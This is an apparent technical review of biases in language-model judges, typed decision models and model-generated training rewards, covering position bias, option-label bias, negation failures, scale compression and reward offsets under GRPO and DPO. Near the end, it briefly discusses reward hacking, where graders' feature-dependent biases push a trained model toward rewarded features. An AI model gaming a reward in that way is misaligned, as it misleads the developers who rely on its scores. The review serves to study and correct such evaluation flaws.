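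On 924 pairs in total, a Qwen3 judge would not have opened with a verdict in both orders. The first-token readout flipped on 829 of these (89.7%), while the verdicts in the full replies flipped on 439 (47.5%). In 827 of the 829 flips, the first-token readout favored the first answer in both orders. Before reasoning about the pair, the model apparently has little evidence for either answer, so even a modest offset toward the first slot decides nearly every case.

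The accuracy of the two readouts, however, differed by less than one percentage point in seven of ten set-ups, and by 6.7 points at most. A judge that picks whichever answer comes first in both orders is right once and wrong once, so it is 50% accurate on that pair. The verdicts in the full replies were also close to chance on these difficult pairs, so replacing them with "always the first" lowered accuracy only slightly.

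Villuri and colleagues conclude that the forced readout misleads people who audit a judge much more than people who use one. This is true only if users vary the order of the answers. If a developer always lists a new model's answer first, the new model will win nearly all of these pairs under a forced readout.

The effect might not extend to other judges. All 924 pairs come from Qwen3 models, because the other two models had only 19 pairs to examine, and the study includes no large or commercial models. The effect also doesn't readily explain the bias of typed decision models. Five of the eight typed models in the October comparison come from the Qwen family, and four of those five favour the second slot.

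A practical compromise is to read the first token when it is a verdict and generate the full reply only when it isn't. In these experiments, that avoided 85.5% of the full replies. Some errors would remain, because the judges sometimes opened with one letter but chose the other by the end of the reply, on up to 5.5% of the pairs where they opened with a verdict.

### Two identical answers

If two answers are identical, any preference between them must come from their position or labels, so such a pair seems like an ideal content-free comparison. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) let judges declare a tie on such pairs and counted how often they named a winner anyway. The title refers to the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness.

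In a preliminary experiment, three open models judged 40 pairs of identical ordinary text, 40 pairs of empty answers and 40 pairs that contained only whitespace. All three declared a tie on every ordinary pair, but Llama 3.1 8B named a winner for all 80 blank pairs. Pooling all 120 pairs would give it a false preference rate of 67%, even though it showed no false preference on ordinary text. The 80 blank comparisons repeated just two prompts, so they are much weaker evidence than 80 different prompts would be. Still, they are another case where a model's behaviour on blank inputs poorly predicts its behaviour on real ones.

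Passing the test on ordinary text is also weak evidence that a judge has no position bias. Usami and colleagues gave the judges 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements. Llama named a winner every time, and on 58 of the pairs it picked the same slot in both orders. Qwen2.5 14B picked the same slot in both orders on 32 pairs, and Qwen2.5 32B on 5. Judges that pass the test probably do so because they can detect that the two texts are identical and that a tie is correct, much as a guard model can detect that a blank message is safe. The judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* also declared a tie on identical answers, despite their strong position bias on similar ones.

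A judge that always declares a tie would pass this test but be useless. The main experiment therefore used 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a public set of better and worse answers, to test whether judges declare a tie between identical answers and whether they choose the better of two different ones. For a judge to count as useful, the lower end of the one-sided 95% interval for its rate of choosing the better answer had to be at least 75%, with ties counted as failures. Each judge received a neutral instruction and a strict one. Neither judge named a winner for any of the 102 identical pairs under either instruction. The table shows the results for the pairs with a better answer, which each judge saw in both orders.

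| Judge and instruction | Better answer chosen | Lower bound | Ties (of 204) | Wrong choices (of 204) | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, neutral | 82.4% | 77.9% | 1 | 35 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 32B, strict | 58.8% | 53.9% | 67 | 16 | No |
| Qwen3.6 35B, neutral | 87.3% | 83.3% | 3 | 23 | Yes |
| Qwen3.6 35B, strict | 79.4% | 74.5% | 14 | 28 | No |

With the strict instruction, both judges passed the identical-answer test but missed the threshold for usefulness, Qwen3.6 by half a percentage point. With the neutral instruction, gpt-oss-120b met the usefulness threshold but failed the identical-answer test, because it named a winner for 2 of the 102 identical pairs. That was too many to establish that its true rate of naming a winner for such pairs was below the 5% limit, although it doesn't show that the rate was above 5%.

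A judge can also do well overall but poorly in one area. On another 485 questions, Qwen3.5 35B never named a winner when the two answers were identical, and it was useful under both instructions. But under the strict instruction, it agreed with the benchmark in only 58 of the 154 comparisons that tested precise instruction-following (37.7%).

### Asking in both orders

The simplest remedy is to ask in both orders and average the probabilities. Suppose the evidence for answer X is 0.3 and the offset toward the first slot is 0.8. X gets 75% when it comes first and 38% when it comes second. The average is 56%, so X wins, in line with the evidence. The method works even if the offset differs from pair to pair, as long as it is the same in both orders of each pair. PriDe, the correction for exam letters, subtracts one average prior, so it doesn't adjust for such differences.

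Averaging over both orders doubles the computation and improves accuracy only slightly. For the eight typed models, Lukassen and colleagues measured changes of −0.2 to +3.8 percentage points, and only Tev1's gain was clearly above zero. Tev1 changed its verdict when the order was swapped on about a quarter of the pairs. A single order gives the right answer on roughly half of those pairs, so Tev1's gain of 3.8 points implies that averaging was right on about 65% of them. These pairs are mostly close calls, and the judge has only weak evidence to decide them once averaging removes the offset.

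When a judge returns only text, there are no probabilities to average. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) proposed asking the judge for an explanation and then a numerical score for each answer, and collecting several scores with each answer in both positions. Another option is to declare a tie if the verdicts from the two orders disagree, a procedure that *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) traces to the early MT-Bench work. To measure a judge's accuracy, *Amulet* (2025) counts a pair as correct only if the judge chooses the better answer in both orders, so a judge that guessed at random would score 25% rather than 50%.

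*JudgeLM* (2023) argues that judging each pair twice doubles the compute and leaves the judge as biased as before. It adds a swapped copy of each comparison to the judge's training data instead, with the scores swapped to match, so that position no longer predicts the verdict. If this worked fully, it could make the second request unnecessary, but one would still need the swap test to find out whether it had worked.

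### Allowing ties

Ties let a judge avoid a choice that the order would otherwise decide. Whether this helps depends on what a tie costs. For Qwen2.5 32B, the strict instruction reduced wrong choices from 35 to 16 but increased ties from 1 to 67 and produced one unreadable reply. If that reply counts as a wrong choice and a tie costs t times as much as one, the totals are:

neutral: 35 + t

strict: 17 + 67t

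The strict instruction is therefore better only when a tie is less than about 27% as bad as a wrong choice. That might be true if a person reviews the ties, but not if the software has to select an answer. For Qwen3.6 35B, the strict instruction increased both ties and wrong choices, so it was worse no matter how bad a tie is.

Encouraging ties doesn't necessarily remove the effect of order either. With the neutral instruction, Qwen2.5 32B chose the better answer 87.3% of the time in one order and 77.5% in the other. With the strict instruction, the figures were 46.1% and 71.6%. Usami and colleagues caution that changes in the serving software or the sequence of requests might have contributed.

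### Multicalibration

Asking in both orders can't correct a preference for long answers. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) tries to correct several biases together through multicalibration, which requires the judge's confidence to be calibrated within many overlapping groups of comparisons, not just on average. Suppose a judge gives the longer answer an 80% chance of being preferred in one group, but people prefer it in only 65% of those cases. The judge's probabilities could still look well calibrated overall if it made the opposite error in another group, but multicalibration would correct both.

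The method, CaLLM, leaves the judge unchanged and works as follows:

1. The judge compares each pair once and states its confidence that the first answer is better.
2. A language model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content, and the software computes a compressed version of the difference between the two lists.
3. A separate algorithm learns from human preferences how to adjust the judge's confidence, using the original confidence and these differences. It can look for groups with systematic errors without being told what they are.

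The researchers tested CaLLM on five datasets with an open judge of 30 billion parameters. They measured the largest calibration error among groups defined by position, by length and by whether an answer came from the judge's own model family. CaLLM reduced this error by a median of 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best reductions from the other methods, which included averaging over both orders, were 36%, 22% and 31%. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and from 63% to 69% on a set of about 74,000 safety-related comparisons. Naming the groups reduced the remaining errors further.

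These gains depend on human labels, which averaging doesn't need. Some of the added accuracy may come from learning people's preferences directly from the content of the answers, as well as correcting the judge. If the annotators favour long answers, CaLLM will learn to favour them too. It also did less well on small datasets. On RewardBench, which has about 3,000 comparisons, averaging over both orders left a smaller position error than CaLLM did until the researchers told CaLLM which position each answer had.

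CaLLM makes the judge's confidence match human preferences within groups, but unlike the swap test, it does not require the same answer to win in both orders. A judge could therefore meet CaLLM's standard and still change its verdict on individual pairs when the answers are swapped. Averaging over both orders guarantees that the order makes no difference.

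## Typed decision models that return probabilities without text

In a request to a typed decision model, the caller writes a label for each option, such as "billing", and usually a definition, such as "invoices, payments and refunds". The caller can use the definition to state a rule that the model could not otherwise know. Several studies from late 2026 found that these models often choose an option by its label instead of its definition.

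A request to Jev can contain several questions about one text. A Choice question picks one of up to 255 options, a Score question places the text on a scale of ordered levels, and a Noul question returns the probability of "yes". In an example from AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, and ordinary code then checks whether the customer is eligible.

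A language model that writes its answer runs once for every token. The open typed models run once per decision, and several questions about the same text can share the work of reading it. Tang and Zheng report that TypeSafe charges $0.042 per million input tokens for Jev and nothing for output, so a million requests of 200 tokens each would cost about $8.40. TypeSafe gives response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds, but one independent study measured a median of 1.15 seconds for one label and 1.22 seconds for 17 labels requested together. At these prices, a developer can check every message or support ticket and send only the uncertain cases to a larger model or a person.

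### Two different faults

A model with a prior bias toward "hold" answers "hold" too often whatever the ticket says, even if the options have no definitions. Azizi and colleagues studied a separate fault, option-label bias, in which the model follows an option's label instead of its definition. If a company defines "escalate" as "the customer is on the Enterprise plan and asks for money back", a model with this fault might escalate an angry message from a customer on the free plan who wants no refund. Testing the model on an empty ticket may not reveal this fault, because the error depends on what the message says.

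To separate the two sources of information, the experiment removed or exchanged labels and definitions in 833 items from SST-2, RTE and CB. It tested three versions of LAYA, a family of small open models, and VON, another open model. The table shows accuracy (%).

| Model | Labels and definitions | Labels only | Definitions only, options named A, B, … | Neither | Definitions under the wrong labels |
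|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAYA-TD | 84.9 | 85.6 | 79.7 | 56.9 | 13.6 |
| LAYA-EN | 86.7 | 86.2 | 81.2 | 55.2 | 12.4 |
| LAYA-ML | 79.2 | 75.9 | 75.3 | 55.9 | 21.8 |
| VON | 85.1 | 51.0 | 85.1 | 51.0 | 85.1 |

LAYA-TD can use the definitions, since it scores 79.7% from them alone. But when it also has labels, deleting every definition makes no difference. With the definitions under the wrong labels, its accuracy is 13.6%, close to the 15% or so that a model that ignored definitions would get. Most of these items have two options, so such a model would be right only on the items it got wrong before the definitions were moved.

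On these datasets the label already names the answer, so relying on it is reasonable. Azizi and colleagues therefore built PolicyBench, the set of synthetic support tickets on which they also compared readouts. Its seven escalation rules appear only in the option definitions. In the main version, the other option's definition states the opposite of the rule. An earlier version said "none of the above applies", and some models favored whichever definition was more specific. Half of the tickets should be escalated. The last three models in the table are ordinary language models, scored by the probability of each option's label.

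| Model | "escalate" and "hold" | A and B | "escalate" and "hold" exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAYA-TD | 74.2 | 89.3 | 83.6 |
| LAYA-EN | 79.1 | 86.9 | 53.0 |
| LAYA-ML | 63.5 | 63.1 | 67.3 |
| VON | 85.2 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9 | 90.9 | 83.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.3 | 87.7 | 86.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 | 51.4 | 50.0 |

Renaming the options A and B raised LAYA-TD's accuracy by 15.1 percentage points, and using unrelated words or digits instead gave most of that gain. LAYA-TD was also more accurate with the labels swapped than with the correct labels. It can't simply be choosing the label that fits the ticket, because swapping the labels would then have lowered its accuracy as much as it lowered LAYA-EN's.

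Part of the explanation is that meaningful labels also create a prior bias. With the labels "escalate" and "hold", LAYA-TD gave 63.4% of tickets the same verdict as an empty ticket. With A and B, the share was 52.4%, close to the 50% that a perfect model would have on a balanced set. Neutral labels do not always prevent prior bias, however. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer to 98.6% of tickets when the options were A and B.

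### Tracing the effect to the input

Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) had already found option-label bias in Jev itself in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*. They took 1,200 yes/no questions with written definitions and swapped the two labels. A model that follows the definitions should choose the same definition after the swap, and so return the other label. With the labels "yes" and "no", Jev chose a different definition for 32.5% of the questions, and LAYA for 76.9%. With the labels 0 and 1, the shares were 2.1% and 6.5%. Random strings such as "xg6a6" did about as well as 0 and 1. Repeating identical requests changed at most 1.3% of Jev's decisions, so random variation between runs can't explain the 32.5%.

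The title of an early version of their paper attributed the fault to the decision head, the component that scores the options. Azizi and colleagues disagree, because ordinary language models with no such component have the same fault. They found a different cause by comparing the code of LAYA and VON. LAYA writes each option into the model's input as "label: definition", whereas VON writes only the definition and uses the label afterwards to name the answer.

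They then changed that one expression in both programs and left the models' weights alone:

- Without labels in its input, LAYA-TD scored 89.1% on PolicyBench whatever the options were called. On the three public datasets, its accuracy with definitions under the wrong labels rose from 13.6% to 80.7%.
- With labels added to its input, VON's accuracy on the public datasets fell from 85.1% to 22.8% when the definitions were under the wrong labels.

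The LAYA result was bound to happen, since a model can't follow a label it never receives. The VON result is more informative, because VON began to follow labels without being trained to.

However, a label in the input doesn't always cause the fault. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) moved each label onto another option's definition in 951 synthetic questions and counted how often the model chose the option with the correct label. LAYA-EN did so for 53% of the questions, and a version fine-tuned on similar questions did so for 59%. Adding training examples with altered labels reduced the share to 11%, although the input still contained the labels. The examples that helped had labels attached to the wrong definitions, which forces a model to use the definitions. Adding only examples with neutral labels left the share at 52%.

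Khan and colleagues also blocked the flow of information from each label to the marker token where LAYA reads that option's score, in layers 14 to 17 of the network's 28. In the ordinary fine-tuned version, this cut label-following from 67% to 16% on a sample of 320 questions and left accuracy with normal labels at 90%. In models trained on altered labels, blocking the definitions instead brought label-following back to 56–58%, so these models still use the labels but normally give the definitions more weight. The training carried over only partly to new subjects. One such model followed the label on 9% of questions like those in its training data and on 27% of questions about subjects it had not seen.

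All of this evidence about mechanism comes from open models. Jev's answers change with the labels, so the labels must reach the model in some form. However, nobody outside TypeSafe can check how the software presents them to the model or which part of the model uses them.

### When contextual calibration helps

Azizi and colleagues applied contextual calibration to PolicyBench, with an empty ticket as the content-free input. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

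| Model | "escalate" and "hold" | A and B | "escalate" and "hold" exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAYA-TD | +3.9 | −4.2 | −4.9 |
| LAYA-EN | −7.5 | −4.0 | +6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.5 | +0.8 | +7.2 |
| VON | −35.2 | −35.2 | −35.2 |

VON's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 50.0%. The empty ticket removes the customer's message but keeps the definitions, and VON answers by comparing the message with the definitions. An empty message doesn't come from an Enterprise customer who wants a refund, so "hold" is the right answer for a rule like that one, just as "safe" is the right answer when a guard model gets a blank message. Azizi and colleagues conclude that VON's reply to the empty ticket already contains the signal VON uses to answer, and that dividing by this reply removes the signal.

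The correction probably ruins the threshold, since for a single rule it doesn't change the ranking of the tickets. Suppose VON gives an empty ticket a 1% probability of "escalate" and gives real tickets between 5% and 95%. The correction moves the threshold from 50% to 1%, so VON escalates every ticket. Giving every ticket the same answer yields exactly 50% accuracy on a balanced set.

For LAYA-TD and Qwen2.5-7B with meaningful labels, the reply to the empty ticket apparently also reflects an unwanted preference for a label, and removing that preference helps. Azizi and colleagues therefore recommend the correction only for models that use labels, but LAYA-EN uses labels and lost 7.5 points with the correction in the ordinary configuration. The only safe way to decide whether to use the correction is to test it on tickets with known answers.

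### Negated questions

Even a model that follows definitions can ignore a negation in the question. Azizi and colleagues put "Is it false that" in front of yes/no questions from seven tasks. This reverses the correct answer, so a probability of 0.9 for "yes" should become about 0.1, but the four typed models returned almost the same probability as before. LAYA-TD's accuracy fell from 64.2% to 35.8%, and VON's from 73.8% to 26.3%. The two figures for each model add up to about 100%, as expected if its answers stayed the same while the correct answers reversed. Telling the models to pay attention to the negation had almost no effect. A developer who asked one of these models "is it false that the request is authorized" would usually get the opposite of the correct answer.

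Jev seems to handle negation much better than Qwen3.8-27B. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Jev 480 pairs of questions of the form "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?". The two probabilities of "yes" should sum to one, and Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average. A model that ignored "not" and gave "yes" a probability of 0.9 both times would be off by 0.8. Qwen3.8-27B, with a first-token readout, was off by 0.293 on average and answered "no" to both questions in 196 of the pairs.

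Li and colleagues found a slight lean toward "yes" in Jev. When they asked about three labels separately, and exactly one applied, its "yes" probabilities summed to 1.14 on average instead of 1. They did not test the "Is it false that" wording, so Jev could have trouble with it.

### Confidence that points the wrong way

Developers often accept a typed model's answer when its confidence is high and send the rest to a stronger model. This works only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than correct ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. On the three public datasets, LAYA-TD's AUROC was 0.81 with ordinary labels and 0.24 with the definitions under the wrong labels. In the second case, its wrong answers usually had higher confidence than its correct ones. VON's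 AUROC was 0.81 in both cases.

The reversal occurs because LAYA-TD answers by the label rather than the definition. When the two contradict each other, the model is right mainly on items it would normally get wrong, and those tend to be the items it is unsure about. A confidence threshold would then send many of the correct answers for review and accept the errors. This is an extreme case, since few developers would attach a definition to a label that plainly contradicts it. Still, the result means that high confidence is not evidence that the model followed the definition.

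### The two-call test and other remedies

To test whether a model uses the labels, Azizi and colleagues propose sending the same question twice with different labels but the same definitions. If the probabilities are identical, the model resembles VON, and the definitions have to be complete because the model gets no information from the labels. If the probabilities differ, the labels are affecting the answer. The test doesn't require labelled data or access to the model's weights. With Jev, it would be sensible to repeat a request unchanged first, since its answers vary slightly.

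The table compares the remedies they measured on LAYA-TD. Without any remedy, its accuracy was 74.2% on PolicyBench and 84.9% on the public datasets.

| Remedy | PolicyBench (%) | Public datasets (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the options A, B, … | 89.3 | 79.7 | None |
| Leave labels out of the model's input | 89.1 | 80.7 | Access to the code |
| Contextual calibration | 78.1 | – | One extra call per question |
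| Instruction to ignore the labels | 75.6 | – | None |
| Ask with both sets of labels and set aside disagreements | 89.2 on the 81% that remain | – | One extra call per item |

Neutral labels are the best choice when the definitions contain a rule that the original labels don't convey. On the public datasets, where the original labels are informative, neutral labels lowered performance by about 5 points. The drop was much larger when Sun and colleagues tested LAYA on 683 questions with three to sixteen options, where replacing the labels with letters lowered accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8%.

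When the labels can't be changed, asking the model twice, once with the ordinary labels and once with another set, is a useful way to find errors. LAYA-TD's answer under the ordinary labels was wrong on 90% of the tickets where its two answers disagreed, and these errors made up two thirds of all its errors. The check misses errors that the model makes under both sets of labels, and a model that can't do the task at all may still give matching answers nearly every time.

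### Rating scales

Score questions in the open models can't use neutral names, because each level's label is also its definition. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *More Choices, Fewer Decisions* that models also use too few of the levels on graded scales. They tested Jev and eight open models on 40 datasets with 5,000 items each. The options formed a graded scale in 36 of the datasets and were unordered categories, such as topics, in the other four. They presented every dataset as questions with a fixed list of candidates.

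To measure how much of a scale a model uses, they calculate an effective number of levels:

effective levels = exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k)

Here p_k is the share of verdicts at level k. A model that uses five levels equally has 5 effective levels, and one that gives 80% to one level and 20% to another has 1.65. The gap is the percentage by which a model's effective number falls below that of the correct answers. If the correct answers are spread evenly over five levels, the second model has a gap of 67%. In nearly all the graded datasets, the models' verdicts had fewer effective levels than the correct answers.

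A second experiment used 1,400 items from each of three datasets with continuous scores, on toxicity and text similarity. It divided the same scores into between 2 and 14 levels of about equal size, and also varied the order of the options.

| Model | Accuracy, graded scales (%) | Gap, graded scales (%) | Gap, unordered categories (%) | Gap with 2 levels (%) | Gap with 14 levels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
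| Jev | 37.7 | 25.9 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 45.6 |
| KEV-0.8B | 28.8 | 31.1 | 13.4 | 22.7 | 73.5 |
| KEV-4B | 33.4 | 32.8 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 31.6 |
| KEV-9B | 35.0 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 25.1 |

Jev had almost no gap on DBPedia, which has 14 categories, so a long list of options doesn't cause the gap by itself. The part of the scale that the models favour also varies between datasets. On one toxicity scale with 14 equally common levels, Jev gave 66.2% of its verdicts to the lowest level, but on other datasets its most common verdict was in the middle or near the top. Shuffling the options reduced Jev's gap on six graded datasets from 35.0% to 29.7%, so their order explains only a small part of it.

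Some of the gap would occur even in an unbiased model. A forecaster who has to name the more likely outcome will say "dry" every day if the chance of rain never exceeds 40%, even if it rains on a third of the days. Graded scales have the same problem when neighbouring levels are hard to tell apart. With 14 levels, the KEV-4B and KEV-9B models spread their average probability over almost the whole scale, but the most probable level led the next by only 4 to 6 percentage points. A small offset is then enough to decide most verdicts. Where the levels are evenly spaced, taking their probability-weighted average would discard less information than choosing the most probable level.

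Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned the two smaller KEV models on 32,000 examples from eight of the datasets. On new items from those datasets, KEV-4B's gap fell from 53.6% to 14.4%, and its accuracy rose by 15.3 points. On the other 28 graded datasets, KEV-4B's gap fell only from 26.8% to 21.3%, and KEV-0.8B's rose from 25.0% to 29.9%. Training on a particular scale therefore helps a good deal with that scale but may not help with others.

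### Redundant options

A caller can also distort the result by listing several versions of the same option. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (Ahmmed and Tuhin, 2026) tested this on 100 requests, each with one right option and three wrong ones, by adding up to five paraphrases of one wrong option. When a customer asked about the interest rate and annual fee of a credit card, LAYA gave the correct option, an inquiry about card terms, a probability of 91%. With five paraphrases of "finding nearby ATMs" added, that probability fell to 17%, and LAYA chose the original ATM option, at 58%. Over all 100 requests, five paraphrases lowered LAYA's accuracy from 88% to 56%, and that of a small Qwen3 model trained for typed decisions from 96% to 57%.

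They attribute part of the problem to the softmax function, which gives every option its own share of the probability. Suppose a model gives the right option 60% and a wrong one 40%. Adding five exact copies of the wrong option, with unchanged scores, reduces the right one to 0.6 / (0.6 + 6 × 0.4) = 20%. The proposed fix estimates from the model's internal representations how many near-copies each option has, and subtracts the logarithm of that number from the option's score:

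corrected score = score / T − ln(number of near-copies, including itself)

T is the temperature used for confidence calibration. In the example, this divides each copy's weight by six, so the right option returns to 60% and the six copies share the other 40%.

But this dilution alone can't change the verdict, because the right option at 20% is still ahead of each copy at 13%. Something must also raise a wrong option's score above the right one's. The Qwen3 model scores each option separately, so the likely reason is that paraphrases get different scores, and five more of them give the wrong answer five more chances to get the top score. With five paraphrases, the correction raised the model's accuracy from 57% to 74%.

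In LAYA, the options also influence one another inside the network, and the correction left accuracy at 56%. Ahmmed and Tuhin therefore fine-tuned LAYA with a mask that prevents the options from exchanging information. This raised accuracy to 74% with five paraphrases but lowered it from 88% to 78% with none. They avoided this loss by using the modified model only when two options have very similar wording. With 100 requests per test, the 95% intervals for 56% and 74% overlap slightly. On a set of banking questions, the gain was only 3 points. Neither fix has been shown to work for Jeva-4B, a third open model, whose accuracy on those questions fell from 30% to 11%.

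Adding options can lower accuracy even when they aren't duplicates. When Ahmmed and Tuhin replaced one wrong option with six distinct subcategories, LAYA's accuracy fell from 88% to 77%. A moderation policy that lists many kinds of violation next to a single "allowed" option has a similar structure, although they did not test one.

Grouping the options into stages can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the model. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) tested two ways of having Jev and LAYA sort requests from CLINC150 into 150 categories. The first method had the model choose among all 150 directly. The second combined the model's probabilities for ten broad groups with its probabilities for the categories within each group. The two-stage method lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised LAYA's by 21.3. LAYA may have improved because the lists were shorter, since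 its documentation warns about questions with many options.

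## Preference labels and rewards produced by models

Developers turn a model's verdicts into a training signal in two ways. In the first, a model compares pairs of answers, and developers use its preference labels to train a reward model that scores individual answers. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the second, a model scores the answers directly during reinforcement learning.

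### Labels from the probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)"

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an Anthropic chatbot to be harmless without any human labels for harmlessness. A second model, the feedback model, received a conversation, two possible replies marked (A) and (B), and one of 16 written principles for choosing between them. The prompt ended with "The answer is:". The researchers used the renormalised probabilities of the two options as the label, which might be 0.7 for (A) and 0.3 for (B). They made 182,831 such comparisons and combined them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness to train the reward model.

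These soft labels worked much better than hard labels of 0 and 1, probably because the feedback model's confidence was fairly well calibrated. When the feedback model reasoned first, it usually named the better reply in its reasoning, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1. Chatbots trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and a range of 40% to 60% helped more.

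A probability of 99% is 4.6 in log-odds and 60% is 0.41, so the limit shrinks the difference in score that the reward model has to learn. It also reduces the damage from a wrong label but doesn't correct the label. If a preference for "(A)" decided the verdict, the label still favours (A) at 60%.

### Averaging over both orders

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) measured this kind of bias in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, using Google's PaLM 2 models to label pairs of summaries by the probabilities of "1" and "2". The researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted how often a model preferred the same position both times.

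| Labeller | Same position preferred twice | Position favoured in those cases | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (large) | 18% | First, in 94% | 78.0% |
| PaLM 2 S (small) | 21% | Second, in 91% | 73.8% |
| PaLM 2 XS (extra small) | 56% | Second, in 99% | 62.7% |

Reasoning before answering did not remove the labellers' bias. To reduce its effect, Lee and colleagues averaged the probabilities from the two orders. Human raters preferred summaries from a model trained on the large labeller's preferences to those from a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time. The rate was 73% for a model trained on human preferences and 68% for one trained on the extra-small labeller's preferences. Even a labeller with a strong position bias can therefore be useful after averaging, although these runs can't show what would have happened without averaging.

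Averaging the labeller's preferences over both orders keeps the better answer ahead but shrinks its lead. Suppose the evidence for an answer is 1 in log-odds and the offset toward the first position is 2. The labeller gives the answer a 95% probability of being better when it comes first and 27% when it comes second, an average of 61%. An unbiased labeller would give it 73%. A reward model trained on the averaged labels then learns a difference of 0.45 in log-odds instead of 1. Showing each pair once, in random order, gives the same label on average but with more noise.

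Showing the two answers in a fixed order can distort the labels much more. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) reports that its AI labellers favoured the second position. They agreed with humans 63.0% of the time when the better answer came first and 69.3% of the time when it came second.

### What an offset does to a reward

Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares answers to the same prompt. The model writes a group of answers, and the grader gives each one a reward r. The software then calculates an advantage for each answer:

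advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Only differences within the group matter, so the effect of a constant offset depends on the form of the reward. Take two answers to one prompt, with evidence of 0 and 1 that they are correct, and a grader with an offset of 3 toward "correct":

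| Reward | Without offset | With an offset of 3 | Difference without offset | Difference with offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 and 1 | 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.50 and 0.73 | 0.95 and 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Verdict at a threshold of 0.5 | borderline and pass | pass and pass | up to 1 | 0 |

If the rewards are log-odds, the offset raises both rewards and their average equally, so it cancels when the average is subtracted. If they are probabilities, the offset pushes both answers toward the flat end of the sigmoid curve and shrinks the difference between them by a factor of eight. If they are pass/fail verdicts, both answers pass and the difference disappears. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) notes that a group in which every answer earns the full reward has zero variance and gives GRPO no useful signal.

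A lenient grader will still fail some answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give a formula for how much signal remains, assuming that errors depend only on whether an answer is correct:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

J is the average reward for a right answer minus the average reward for a wrong one. If a grader accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, J is 0.6. If a more lenient version accepts 60% of wrong answers and rejects 2% of right ones, J falls to 0.38. Subtracting the group average removes the extra reward that both kinds of answer receive, but it can't reverse the fall in J.

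### Dividing by the spread

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, which can undo the compression of probabilities. In a group of two, rewards of 0.50 and 0.73 give advantages of −1 and +1, and so do rewards of 0.95 and 0.98. If the offset is the grader's only fault, the trained model gets the same signal as it would without the offset.

The division also magnifies any other small difference. Suppose the software adds a bonus of 0.05 for a short answer, and only the worse answer is short. Without the offset, the worse answer scores 0.55 and still loses to the better answer's 0.73. With the offset, it scores 1.00 and beats 0.98, and the division turns this lead of 0.02 into a full advantage of +1. Rounding and random variation in the grader's output can have the same effect if the offset does not compress them along with the evidence.

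*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, and notes that the two have essentially the same advantages after division. In its experiment, the model improved faster and reached higher rewards when trained without the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also reports better and more varied answers without the division when the rewards came from a noisy reward model. Removing the division made little difference when the rewards were noiseless.

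Dividing by the spread is not always harmful. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained models to recommend items, with rewards based on how many people had named each item. In the worst case, the division could give an item named by one person in 40 the same advantage as an item named by all 40, but it still helped a model with 2 billion parameters.

### Offsets that depend on the answer

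An offset that varies with a feature of the answer does not cancel, even when the reward is in log-odds:

reward = evidence + b + c × feature

Here b is the constant part of the offset, and the feature is 1 if the answer has it and 0 if not. Suppose c is 2. A good answer with evidence of 1 and no feature gets b + 1, while a worse answer with evidence of 0 and the feature gets b + 2. The worse answer gets the higher reward whatever b is, so training makes the feature more common. Once every answer in a group has the feature, c cancels too, and the reward doesn't push the model to drop it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar equation and defines reward hacking as a rise in the average bias term during training.

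Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, measured how strongly a model can pick up such a bias from its training labels. They signed answers with first names associated with a gender and an ethnicity, then simulated 60 annotators whose average lean toward each favoured group was about 1.0 in log-odds. They trained models on the annotators' labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. A model that used both kinds of name equally often before training used the favoured kind with a probability of 0.96 afterwards, which is 3.2 in log-odds, or about three times the annotators' lean.

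The theory behind DPO explains why the bias can grow. If the model fully learns a lean of c, training multiplies its odds of showing the feature by exp(c/β), where β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. With c = 1 and β = 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4, and a weaker penalty allows a larger increase. The annotators were simulated people, but the same labels from a model would have the same effect.

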